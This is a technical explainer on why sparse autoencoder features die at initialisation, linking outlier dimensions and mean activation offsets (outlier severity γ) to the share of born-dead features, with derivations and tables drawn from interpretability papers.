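# Dead features in sparse autoencoders: how activation outliers and mean offsets stop features firing at initialisation

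## Sparse autoencoders and features that never fire

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, to split those activations into parts that a person can interpret. Each part, called a feature, is a direction in the space of activations, with a number for how strongly it is present on a given input. On some networks, most of an SAE's features are dead, meaning that they never respond to any input. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on a range of networks. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, while 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. They trace much of the difference to the average activation vector. When this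 vector is large, it largely determines, before training begins, which features can fire. Most of the direct evidence for this explanation comes from their paper.

### Why an SAE has more features than dimensions

When a network processes a token (a piece of a word, a patch of an image, an amino acid), each layer produces an activation vector, a list of d numbers. Each position in that list is a neuron. Individual neurons are poor units to study because one neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

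The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are active at once. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of artificial activations, placed 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. The average cosine between a direction and its closest neighbour was about 0.15, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is complete overlap.

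Recovering such directions is a sparse dictionary learning problem. The task is to find a large set of directions, called the dictionary, so that a few of them at a time add up to each observed vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that features found this way score higher than neurons on an automated measure of interpretability. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). According to Anthropic's summary of the same title, the layer had 512 neurons and the method found more than 4,000 features.

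### The equations and the starting values

An SAE has one hidden layer with n units, one for each feature, and n is larger than d. It turns an activation vector x into n numbers z, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from those:

z_pre = W_enc (x − b) + b_enc

z = S(z_pre)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The SAE detects feature i using its encoder direction w_i, which is row i of W_enc. It rebuilds the feature's share of x using the decoder direction, which is column i of W_dec. The SAE also subtracts a shared bias b, a vector of d numbers, before encoding and adds it back after decoding. The encoder bias b_enc has one number per feature. The pre-activation of feature i, its score before any sparsity step, is therefore w_i · (x − b) + b_enc,i. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec, b and b_enc to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

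The function S makes z sparse, and SAEs differ mainly in which S they use. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Since it does not limit how many positive values remain, a ReLU SAE also needs an L1 penalty, an extra loss proportional to the sum of the activations in z. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Their code also applies ReLU to remove any negative values among those k. They saw no difference in the training curves with and without this ReLU, because the k largest values are almost always positive. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature during training, leaves pre-activations above it unchanged and sets those below it to zero.

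An invented example with six features and a single input shows how the three functions differ:

| Feature | Pre-activation | ReLU | TopK, k = 2 | JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Features 2 and 6 have negative scores, so they do not fire under any of the functions. TopK also removes features 3 and 5, whose scores are positive but lower than those of features 1 and 4. Real SAEs keep a much smaller share of their features. By default, Simon and colleagues keep 64 of 8,192 for each input, which is less than 1%.

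Their analysis of death at initialisation assumes that each encoder row is drawn as d independent numbers from a normal distribution and scaled to length one, which gives it a uniformly random direction. It assumes that both biases start at zero, so the pre-activation of feature i is w_i · x. Gao and colleagues also draw random directions, but they make each encoder row parallel to its decoder column and start b at the geometric median of a sample of activations, a kind of average that a few extreme points cannot move far.

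### Why a dead feature stays dead

A dead feature is one whose activation z_i is zero on every input in the evaluation set. It is dead-by-ReLU if its pre-activation is negative on every input, and dead-by-TopK if its pre-activation is never among the k largest positive values. Every dead-by-ReLU feature is therefore also dead-by-TopK, so dead-by-TopK counts can differ greatly depending on whether they include the dead-by-ReLU features.

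Ordinary training does not repair a dead feature through the feature's own weights. Gradient descent changes a weight according to how the loss L would respond to a small change in it, and w_i affects the loss only through z_i. For one input, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂w_i = (∂L/∂z_i) × (∂z_i/∂z_pre,i) × (x − b)

If ReLU or TopK has set z_i to zero, a slight change in the pre-activation leaves it at zero, except at an exact tie at the cut-off, which practically never occurs. The middle factor is therefore zero, and so is the whole product. A dead feature has z_i = 0 on every input, so no batch updates its encoder row. The gradient on its encoder bias contains the same zero factor, and the gradient on its decoder column is proportional to z_i, so those parameters get no update either. Simon and colleagues state the result for the encoder row in words, but they do not print the formula or the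 extension to the other two parameters, which take a short calculation. A dead feature can start firing only if something outside it changes, such as the shared bias or the weights of features that do fire.

### Counting dead features

A feature can't be tested on every input, so Simon and colleagues count it as dead if it fires on none of 100,000 held-out examples. They chose that number by measuring the death rate on samples of increasing size, which levels off by about 100,000 examples for each type of data. During training, they instead count a feature as dead once it has not fired in the last 256,000 examples, or about 62 batches of 4,096.

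Other groups wait longer before calling a feature dead. Gao and colleagues do so when it has not fired for 10 million tokens. A feature that fires at random on one token in a million has about a 90% chance of not firing in 100,000 tokens, but less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of not firing in 10 million. (Neither paper makes this calculation.) The 100,000-token test would usually count this feature as dead and the 10-million-token test almost never would, so death rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

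Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 features on 200 million artificial samples, then looked for dead features over 1 million samples. They found them in two designs when only 15 features were active on an average input. These were BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number on each input, and the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested portions of the dictionary to rebuild the input on their own and had more dead features. On inspection, the "dead" features did fire occasionally, but far too rarely to be detected in the window used to identify dead features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training had settled into a poor local minimum, a state that no small change to the weights improves.

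Their observation concerns trained SAEs, and it probably does not explain away the death rates on networks like AlphaFold3. Simon and colleagues found that the death rate levels off as the sample grows. If most of the features they count as dead were merely rare, the rate would keep falling noticeably.

### Early reports and remedies

Dead features reduce what an SAE can represent. Simon and colleagues calculate that a dictionary of 32,000 features can hold at most 9,600 concepts if 70% of the features are dead. The surviving features then have to cover more than one concept each, which may bring back the superposition that the SAE was supposed to undo. Gao and colleagues add that dead features make reconstruction substantially worse and waste computation on units that contribute nothing.

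According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), most features in the very wide SAEs of *Towards Monosemanticity* fell into an "ultralow density cluster". These features fired very rarely and had no obvious interpretation. By the strict definition, many of them were rare rather than dead. Anthropic's team blamed the L1 penalty, which they thought suppressed features before training had moved them to a useful direction.

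They also noticed that some neurons in the language model were only weakly active over the whole dataset, so once the SAE had subtracted its shared bias, these neurons gave the encoder a nearly constant input. The rare features had almost all of their encoder weight on those neurons, and this nearly constant input multiplied by the weights acted as an extra negative bias. Simon and colleagues' later explanation also relies on a constant part of the input that lowers pre-activations. In their account a random starting direction is enough, whereas in the Anthropic case training produced the weights responsible.

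Larger dictionaries lost more features. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained at Anthropic in 2024, in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive, so about 65% were dead. In Gao and colleagues' own experiments on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of the 2 million features died without countermeasures. With countermeasures, only 7% died in an SAE of 16 million features on GPT-4.

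Different causes probably explain the gap between the 90% figure and the near-zero share of dead features that Simon and colleagues found on GPT-2. Gao and colleagues describe features that stop firing during training. The proportion grows with dictionary size, and their dictionary was about 250 times larger than the 8,192-feature one that Simon and colleagues used. The standard recipe used by Gao and colleagues also starts the shared bias near the centre of the data, so a large average activation is unlikely to be the cause.

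Researchers have developed several methods for reviving dead features:

- Resampling, from Bricken and colleagues, periodically gives dead features new weights that point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly.
- Ghost gradients, which Jermyn and Templeton described in January 2024 as an improvement on resampling, send an artificial gradient through a reconstruction made from the dead features.
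- AuxK, from Gao and colleagues, adds the loss α‖e − ê‖², where e = x − x̂ is the error that the live features leave, ê is an attempt to rebuild that error from the highest-scoring dead features (typically 512 of them), and α is a small weight, typically 1/32.

These methods all update dead features, which the ordinary loss does not do, but they don't address why features die so much more often on one network than on another.

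### "Born dead" in deep networks and in SAEs

A feature that is dead before the first training step is called born dead. The phrase comes from work on deep ReLU networks, in particular *Dying ReLU and Initialization* by Lu and colleagues (2019), where it describes an entire network. According to *Farkas layers* (2019), Lu and colleagues proved that the probability of a randomly initialised network being born dead approaches one as the number of layers grows. They also found that drawing the weights from a symmetric distribution makes this more likely. *A Weight Initialization Based on the Linear Product Structure for Neural Networks* (2021) also reports that the probability goes to zero as the layers become wider.

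*Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) defines a dead neuron as one that outputs zero on every input in the network's domain, and a dead layer as one whose neurons are all dead. A single dead layer makes the whole network dead, because every later layer then receives the same input whatever the data.

In these terms, a born-dead SAE feature is a dead neuron, and the SAE keeps working with its remaining features. Depth is not a cause, since an SAE has only one hidden layer. Widening a layer protects a deep network by making it less likely that every neuron in the layer is dead, but widening a ReLU SAE does not change the expected share of born-dead features, because each added feature is another random draw with the same chance of being born dead.

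The chance that a feature is dead at initialisation depends on where the activations lie. With zero biases, a ReLU feature outputs zero exactly when w_i · x is zero or negative, which is the case in half of the input space. The feature is dead if its random direction w_i puts every activation vector in that half. This hardly ever happens if the vectors scatter around the origin in all directions, but it happens to nearly half of all features if the vectors cluster far from the origin. Simon and colleagues measure this clustering with a ratio they call outlier severity, γ, which is the length of the average activation vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations.

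## Outlier dimensions and mean offsets in network activations

A large γ means a network's activation vectors share a large constant part. Simon and colleagues trace this constant part to a few dimensions that they call outliers. Other researchers use "outliers" for rare extreme values on single tokens, which affect an SAE very differently.

### Outlier dimensions and token outliers

An outlier dimension has a mean that is large compared with its variation from token to token. Simon and colleagues found such dimensions in the layers where most SAE features die. In AlphaFold3 and ESM3, a protein language model, a few dimensions are much larger than the rest on every input, whereas no dimension dominates like this in GPT-2.

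A token outlier is an extreme value that appears on only a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the best-known kind, called massive activations, in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-13B, two dimensions take values of about −1,278 and −788 on the first token of a sequence, while the median magnitude is about 0.4. These two extreme values barely change between sequences. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their averages, the model performed as before, but setting them to zero ruined its predictions. They therefore describe massive activations as biases.

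Such a value is constant across sequences, but not across tokens. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, a single value of −1,278 moves the mean of its dimension by only about −0.3, but gives the dimension a standard deviation of about 20. In general, one spike among N tokens adds √N times as much to the standard deviation as to the mean. (This is a calculation from Sun and colleagues' figures, ignoring the small values on the other tokens.)

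In an invented example with four tokens and three dimensions, an SAE feature has the unit-length encoder direction w = (−0.6, 0.8, 0), and both biases are zero.

| Token | With an outlier dimension | Pre-activation | With a token outlier | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (11, 1, 1) | −5.8 | (40, 1, 1) | −23.2 |
| 2 | (9, 1, −1) | −4.6 | (0, 1, −1) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (11, −1, −1) | −7.4 | (0, −1, −1) | −0.8 |
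| 4 | (9, −1, 1) | −6.2 | (0, −1, 1) | −0.8 |
| Average | (10, 0, 0) | −6.0 | (10, 0, 0) | −6.0 |

Both sets of tokens have the same average vector, and the feature has the same average pre-activation on both. In the set with the outlier dimension, the pre-activation is about 6 below zero on every token, so the feature never fires. In the set with the token outlier, the pre-activation is far below zero only on token 1. On the other three tokens it depends on the remaining dimensions, and the feature fires on token 2.

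The same dimension can show both patterns. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that dimension 1423 of Qwen3-235B has a massive activation on the first token and is also unusually large on most other tokens. They also found persistently large dimensions without massive activations in GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next. In LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, Sun and colleagues found no overlap between the dimensions with massive activations and those that are large on many tokens.

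### Defining μ, σ and γ

In symbols, outlier severity is

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where μ, the activation mean, is the average vector over all tokens, and σ, the activation spread, has one entry for each dimension j:

σ_j = √(average of (x_j − μ_j)²)

The double bars denote the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. ‖σ‖² is therefore the total variance, or the average squared distance between a token and the mean μ. Outlier severity γ compares the distance from the origin to μ with the typical distance from μ to a token.

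In the example, the tokens with an outlier dimension have σ = (1, 1, 1), so γ = 10/√3 ≈ 5.8. The tokens with a token outlier have σ ≈ (17.3, 1, 1), so γ ≈ 10/17.4 ≈ 0.6. Both sets have the same mean, but γ is about ten times smaller in the second because its single extreme value adds so much to the spread.

The number of dimensions that carry the offset does not itself affect γ. Simon and colleagues point out that one dimension with a mean of 1,000 gives the same γ as ten dimensions with means of 316. A high γ does guarantee at least one outlier dimension. If every dimension's mean were less than γ times its own standard deviation, ‖μ‖ would be less than γ‖σ‖, which contradicts the definition of γ. An outlier dimension does not guarantee a high γ, because a dimension can be almost constant and still have a mean too small to affect ‖μ‖.

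### Earlier reports from language models

Researchers had described dimensions with unusually large values in language models well before anyone connected them with dead SAE features. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) reported a few such dimensions in six models of the BERT family, and in ELECTRA, XLNet, BART and GPT-2. Disabling them badly damaged the BERT models, although it changed less than 0.0001% of the parameters. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the effect. Disabling 48 of BERT-base's 110 million parameters reduced its performance by nearly 30% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

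Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) called outlier dimensions "rogue dimensions" in *All Bark and No Bite* and measured how far they lie from zero. In the last layer of XLNet, one dimension has a mean of 180, while the other 767 have an overall mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77.

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) encountered outlier dimensions while compressing models to 8-bit numbers, because a few very large values make it hard to store the ordinary ones accurately. They call these dimensions "outlier features", using "feature" to mean one dimension of the activation vector rather than a unit of an SAE. A dimension counts as an outlier if its magnitude is 6 or more on at least 6% of the positions in a sequence. In large models, they found that a dimension meets this criterion in most layers or in none.

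That criterion is looser than the one that matters for γ. A dimension that is large on 6% of tokens and near zero on the rest meets it, but adds more to ‖σ‖ than to ‖μ‖. This may be why Simon and colleagues cite the work once as a study of token-level outliers and once as an early account of the dimensions they study themselves.

### Explanations for outlier dimensions

Kovaleva and colleagues attribute the outlier dimensions in BERT to LayerNorm, a step that standardises the d numbers of each token, multiplies each dimension by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. In the outlier dimensions, the weight and bias are large. BERT's layers end with this step, so a large bias directly produces a mean offset by adding the same number to every token in that dimension. This can't be the whole explanation for other models. Qiu and colleagues report that He and colleagues (2024) found persistent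 outlier dimensions in GPT-style models even without the LayerNorm weights.

Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of the values in outlier dimensions correlates with how often a token occurs in the pre-training data, in both BERT and RoBERTa. If so, the values differ between tokens, and these dimensions contribute to the spread of the activations as well as to their mean.

Qiu and colleagues propose that outlier dimensions let a network control the scale of its other dimensions. Many recent language models contain RMSNorm, which divides each token's activations by their root mean square. One very large activation raises the root mean square and so shrinks all the others. For example, if a token has 1,000 activations, all of magnitude 1, RMSNorm leaves them unchanged. If one of them grows to 100, the root mean square rises to about 3.3 and the other 999 shrink to about 0.3.

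To test this, they trained language models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens each. Replacing the normalisation with a function that treats each dimension separately lowered the largest activation from 6,000 to 73, but raised the final loss from 1.964 to 2.216. The largest activation in the unmodified model probably comes from massive activations on a few tokens, so this comparison alone provides little evidence about outlier dimensions.

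A second comparison is more informative because its baseline model already has a learned gate in its attention layers that suppresses massive activations. Adding another gate after RMSNorm, which lets the model rescale its activations directly, lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss. In a larger model, the same change greatly reduced a persistent outlier in dimension 304. Without the added gate, that model had learned an RMSNorm weight as low as 0.004 for dimension 304 and close to 1 for most others. The outlier therefore rescaled the other values during normalisation, and the small weight then almost removed it, as the proposal predicts. Qiu and colleagues did not investigate why such rescaling helps training.

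Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace massive activations to a single dimension in the input of one feed-forward layer. When that dimension's value on a token passes a threshold, the layer's output contains massive activations.

None of this work explains why outlier severity differs so much between architectures and types of data, which Simon and colleagues list as an open question. The rescaling account comes from experiments on language models, but Simon and colleagues found the most severe offsets in protein and vision models.

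### Measured values and token length

Simon and colleagues report a γ below 1 for GPT-2, about 8 for layer 24 of ESM3 and about 15 for AlphaFold3. γ also varies between layers of the same network, and is about 15 for layer 9 of ESM3. Because γ is a ratio, it does not measure the absolute size of the activations. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 have nearly the same γ, but the mean vector has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and about 500 in layer 9 of ESM3.

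Before computing these values, Simon and colleagues rescaled every token's activation vector to the same length, because length does not affect which features are dead at initialisation when the biases are zero. Making a vector ten times longer multiplies the pre-activations of all features by ten, which changes neither their signs nor their order, so the same features pass ReLU and the same features are among the k largest.

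Token length does affect γ. In the example with an outlier dimension, multiplying token 1 by ten gives (110, 10, 10). The feature's pre-activation on that token goes from −5.8 to −58, so the feature stays dead. But γ falls from 5.8 to 0.8, because the one long token raises ‖σ‖ much more than ‖μ‖. If we scale all four tokens to length one before computing γ, it is 7.0 with or without the multiplication.

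This can matter a lot on real data. Across the layers of DINOv3-7B, a vision model, the correlation between unrescaled γ and the rate of feature death was −0.61, so layers with a higher γ tended to have fewer dead features. According to Simon and colleagues, the layers with the most severe outlier dimensions also had the greatest differences in token length, which hid the offset. Rescaling reverses the correlation. This correction follows from how ReLU and TopK work and does not depend on the measured death rates, which reduces the concern that it was chosen to produce the expected result.

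The size of the correction varies widely between models:

| Model | Type | Median ratio of rescaled to unrescaled γ | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B | Vision | 5.3 | 1.1–16.9 |
| ModernBERT-Large | Language | 4.3 | 1.0–10.7 |
| GPT-2 | Language | 2.5 | 1.0–4.3 |
| ESM3 | Protein | 1.1 | 1.0–1.3 |
| AlphaFold3 | Protein | 1.1 | one layer only |

Token outliers are a likely reason for the difference in GPT-2. Sun and colleagues list it among the models with massive activations on the first token, which make that token's activation vector far longer than the others. Rescaling limits the influence of such tokens on γ, but they can still distort a mean computed from the original activations. This matters when that mean is used as the centre for an SAE.

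Simon and colleagues describe the rescaling both as scaling each token to length one and as LayerNorm. LayerNorm differs slightly because it subtracts the average of a token's d numbers from each of them before dividing. This subtraction shifts each feature's pre-activation by an amount that depends on the sum of its encoder weights, so it can change the signs and ranking of the pre-activations.

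The difference is small when the offset is concentrated in one dimension. If that dimension has the value a and the rest are near zero, the subtraction removes a vector of length a/√d, which is less than 4% of a in a network with 768 dimensions. If every dimension had the same offset, LayerNorm would remove it completely, but an SAE trained on the original activations would still receive it, so γ would be too low.

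### Outlier severity and cosine similarity

For tokens of length one, γ depends only on how similar the directions of two random tokens are. The derivation is short, though Simon and colleagues do not give it. Let x and y be two tokens drawn independently, and let c be the average of their cosine similarity. Since both have length one, their cosine similarity is x · y. The average of x · y over independent draws is μ · μ, so

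c = ‖μ‖²

The average squared length of a token is ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖², and here it equals 1, so

‖σ‖² = 1 − c

γ = √(c / (1 − c))

An average cosine of 0.5 corresponds to γ = 1, 0.9 to γ = 3, and 0.99 to a γ of about 10. AlphaFold3's γ of 15 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.996, or an angle of about 5 degrees.

Researchers had measured this average for years and called it anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that the vectors of random words in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 point in similar directions, and described them as lying in a narrow cone. In GPT-2, the average cosine was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. The identity shows that this measure reflects the mean offset rather than the shape of the cloud of vectors. For example, a cloud stretched along one direction but centred on the origin has an average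 cosine of zero.

Timkey and van Schijndel measured the same quantity on 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. Their figures convert as follows:

| Model and layer | Average cosine c | γ from the identity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 0.485 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 2.8 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 1.0 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 1.7 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 7.2 |

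The value for layer 6 of GPT-2 agrees with Simon and colleagues, who trained their SAEs on that layer and reported a γ below 1. Ethayarajh's average cosine of 0.6 would give a γ of about 1.2, so the text sample or the way of choosing words makes some difference. Small changes in c also have a large effect on γ as c approaches 1. For the last layer of GPT-2, an average cosine of 0.885 gives a γ of 2.8, while 0.99 would give about 10.

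These figures also explain how GPT-2 can have outlier dimensions but a low γ. In layer 6, three dimensions account for 74% of the average cosine, so most of the offset is in a few dimensions, but the offset is no larger than the spread. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five dimensions that contributed most to the average cosine, it was at most 0.25 in every layer of the four models, which corresponds to a γ of at most 0.58.

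In their data, a single dimension in layer 11 of BERT supplies 88% of an average cosine similarity of 0.506. When token vectors are scaled to length one, a dimension's contribution is the square of its mean, so this dimension's mean is about 0.67 in absolute value, out of a possible 1. A few special tokens could not produce such a mean, so the dimension must be large on most tokens. So at least this dimension does not fit the suggestion by Qiu and colleagues that the outliers reported in BERT largely correspond to massive activations, which would make them token outliers.

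## Deriving the share of features born dead

Simon and colleagues found that most features were already dead before the first training step. They had hypothesised that outlier dimensions cause harm during training, by corrupting gradients or distorting the loss. The random directions of the starting weights are enough to explain why features are born dead, and they lead to a formula for the share of such features that depends on the activations only through γ.

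### A dimension that is always near 1,000

In their example, one dimension has a value of about 1,000 on every token, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If a feature has a weight of +0.01 on the constant dimension, that dimension adds 10 to its pre-activation, w · x. The other dimensions together add a number that varies between tokens with a standard deviation of about 1, because w has length one. The pre-activation is therefore positive on every token and the feature always fires. With a weight of −0.01, the constant dimension adds −10 and the feature never fires.

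Weights as large as 0.01 are common. The squares of a feature's d weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/√d in size, which is 0.036 in a network with 768 dimensions. In such a network, about 78% of features would start with a weight above 0.01 or below −0.01 on the constant dimension. The example comes from Simon and colleagues, and the percentage comes from a short calculation. The content of the token does not affect whether these features fire.

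### Splitting the pre-activation into shift and signal

The same reasoning works for any set of activations. Every token's activation vector is the mean μ plus a deviation from it, so the pre-activation of feature i has two parts:

z_i(x) = w_i · μ + w_i · (x − μ)

The first part is the shift, s_i, which is the same on every token. The second is the signal, r_i(x), which varies with the token and averages zero over all tokens. A feature is dead-by-ReLU if even its largest signal can't make up for a negative shift:

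largest r_i(x) over the evaluation tokens ≤ −s_i

The four-token example from the discussion of outlier dimensions shows both outcomes. Both sets of tokens had the same mean, so the feature had a shift of −6 on each and could fire only on a token whose signal exceeded 6. With the outlier dimension, the signals were 0.2, 1.4, −1.4 and −0.2, so the feature was dead. With the token outlier, they were −17.2, 6.8, 5.2 and 5.2, so the feature fired on the second token.

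This condition is exact, but predicting how many features meet it without computing every pre-activation requires approximating how shifts vary between features and how signals vary between tokens.

### How shifts vary between features

Each encoder row starts as a vector of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, scaled to length one. Its direction is uniformly random because, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, such vectors are spread equally in all directions. If the numbers were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the vectors would fill a cube, and directions towards its corners would come up too often.

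Since all directions are equally likely, we can rotate the axes so that μ lies along the first one. The shift is then ‖μ‖ times the first weight, w_1. The d squared weights add up to 1 and have the same average, so the average of w_1² is 1/d. Positive and negative weights are equally likely, so the shifts have mean zero and variance

‖μ‖² / d

The distribution of w · μ is close to normal when d is large. Simon and colleagues show this by writing w as g/‖g‖, where g is the vector of normal numbers before scaling. The product g · μ is exactly normal, with variance ‖μ‖², and dividing it by ‖g‖, which is close to √d, keeps it nearly normal. *An Exponential Concentration Inequality for the Components of a Uniform Random Vector* (2025) calls this classical result the Maxwell–Poincaré–Borel lemma.

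The normal approximation for shifts causes little error for real networks. *Bounding distributional errors via density ratios* (2019) quotes a bound by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman. For a single projection from d dimensions, it limits the error in the probability of any event to 4/(d − 4). The bound is 0.1 percentage points for the 4,096 dimensions of DINOv3-7B and 1.1 points for the 384 dimensions of AlphaFold3. For the 50-dimensional synthetic activations that Simon and colleagues also use, it is 8.7 points. The paper improves the bound by a factor of more than two, so the approximation is unlikely to cause much error even for these activations.

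### How signals vary between tokens

For a single token, the argument about random directions applies again, with x − μ in place of μ. Across features, the signal on that token has variance ‖x − μ‖²/d. The average of ‖x − μ‖² over tokens is ‖σ‖², the total variance, so the signal on a typical token has variance

‖σ‖² / d

Simon and colleagues argue that most tokens are typical in this sense when d is large and the dimensions are not strongly correlated, because ‖x − μ‖² is then a sum of many separate contributions. With 4,096 independent normal dimensions, for example, ‖x − μ‖² would vary by about 2% between tokens.

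They then assume that any one feature's signals across all tokens also follow a normal distribution with this variance. They need this assumption because the argument so far covers only the signals of many features on one token, and whether a feature is dead depends on its own signals across many tokens.

### The largest of N signals

Suppose a feature's shift is t signal standard deviations below zero. A token makes the feature fire if its signal is more than t standard deviations above zero. For normal signals, the chance of this is 1 − Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. On average, N(1 − Φ(t)) of N independent tokens make the feature fire.

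Simon and colleagues count a feature as dead if this expected number is less than one. The cut-off is therefore a shift of −C signal standard deviations, with

C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so C is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/N. For N = 100,000, C is 4.26.

A calculation for features with different shifts shows how sharp the cut-off is:

| Shift, in signal standard deviations | Expected number of tokens that make the feature fire, out of 100,000 | Chance that it fires on none |
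|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | practically 0 |
| −2 | 2,275 | practically 0 |
| −3 | 135 | practically 0 |
| −4 | 3.2 | 4% |
| −4.26 | 1 | 37% |
| −5 | 0.03 | 97% |
| −6 | 0.0001 | 99.99% |

A feature exactly at the cut-off has a 63% chance of firing at least once, so the rule misclassifies some features near the cut-off. This barely affects the total because the transition is narrow. Using the whole distribution of the largest signal instead of a single cut-off would change the predicted share of dead-by-ReLU features at γ = 5 by less than one percentage point.

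### The dead-by-ReLU share

A feature is dead-by-ReLU if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Shifts have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d, so dividing the cut-off by this number shows how far below average a shift has to be:

(−C‖σ‖/√d) ÷ (‖μ‖/√d) = −C‖σ‖/‖μ‖ = −C/γ

The share of features below that point is

P(dead-by-ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

At γ = 5, for example, the standard deviation of shifts between features is five times that of signals between tokens. The cut-off, 4.26 signal standard deviations below zero, is therefore 0.85 shift standard deviations below zero, and about 20% of a normal distribution lies below that.

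The number of dimensions d cancels because both kinds of spread contain the same factor, 1/√d. A random direction in a larger space tends to have a smaller dot product with any fixed vector, which shrinks the shift and the signal equally. Two networks with the same γ should therefore have the same share of born-dead features, even if one has 384 dimensions and the other 4,096.

Extra dimensions can still lower the dead-by-ReLU share. In the example with the constant dimension near 1,000, the offset stays the same size while the total variance grows with the number of dimensions that vary. With 768 dimensions, ‖σ‖ is about 28 and γ is about 36, so the formula gives a share of 45%. With 4,096 dimensions, ‖σ‖ is about 64 and γ is about 16, so the share falls to 39%.

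The formula also gives the same share for one dimension with a mean of 1,000 as for ten with means of 316, since γ is the same. The shift has variance 1,000²/d in the first case and 10 × 316²/d in the second, which are almost equal. The ten contributions differ in sign and partly cancel, so their sum is about as large as the single large one.

The dead-by-ReLU share goes to zero as γ approaches zero, because −C/γ goes to minus infinity. The share approaches 50% as γ grows without limit, because −C/γ approaches zero. The dead features are then those whose encoder directions point away from μ.

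Features with a positive shift of more than C signal standard deviations have a positive pre-activation on practically every token. By symmetry, they are as common as dead-by-ReLU features. At γ = 15, about 39% of features would be dead-by-ReLU, another 39% would pass ReLU on practically every token, and only about 22% would pass it on some tokens but not others. Simon and colleagues describe these three groups but calculate the size of only the first. Some features in the last group hardly ever fire. At γ = 5, about 8% of all features are alive by this rule but would fire on fewer than 135 of 100,000 tokens.

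### The dead-by-TopK share

TopK sets a higher bar than ReLU. To estimate its height, Simon and colleagues assume that γ is large. Features' shifts are then so far apart that signals rarely change their order, and nearly the same k features win on every token. A feature therefore has to reach roughly the level that separates the k largest shifts from the rest. Since shifts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d, that level is

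t_k‖μ‖/√d, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

For k = 64 and n = 8,192, only one feature in 128 can be above the bar, and t_k is 2.42. A feature can be up to C signal standard deviations below the bar and still have a good chance of clearing it on some token. It is dead if its shift is lower than that:

s_i < t_k‖μ‖/√d − C‖σ‖/√d

Dividing by ‖μ‖/√d as before gives

P(dead-by-TopK) = Φ(t_k − C/γ)

Setting t_k to zero, which lowers the bar to zero, recovers the ReLU formula.

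This share includes the features that are already dead-by-ReLU, so adding the two formulas would count those features twice. Simon and colleagues sometimes include them in the dead-by-TopK share and sometimes don't. For Evo1, a genomic model, one of their plots lists 17% of features as dead-by-ReLU and a separate 79% as dead-by-TopK. Their table of death rates by layer gives 95.9% as dead-by-TopK for the same layer, which is the sum of the two, allowing for rounding. The formula predicts the combined share.

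The predictions for k = 64, n = 8,192 and N = 100,000 are:

| γ | Dead-by-ReLU | Dead-by-TopK, including dead-by-ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0% | 3% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 61% |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| No upper limit | 50% | 99.2% |

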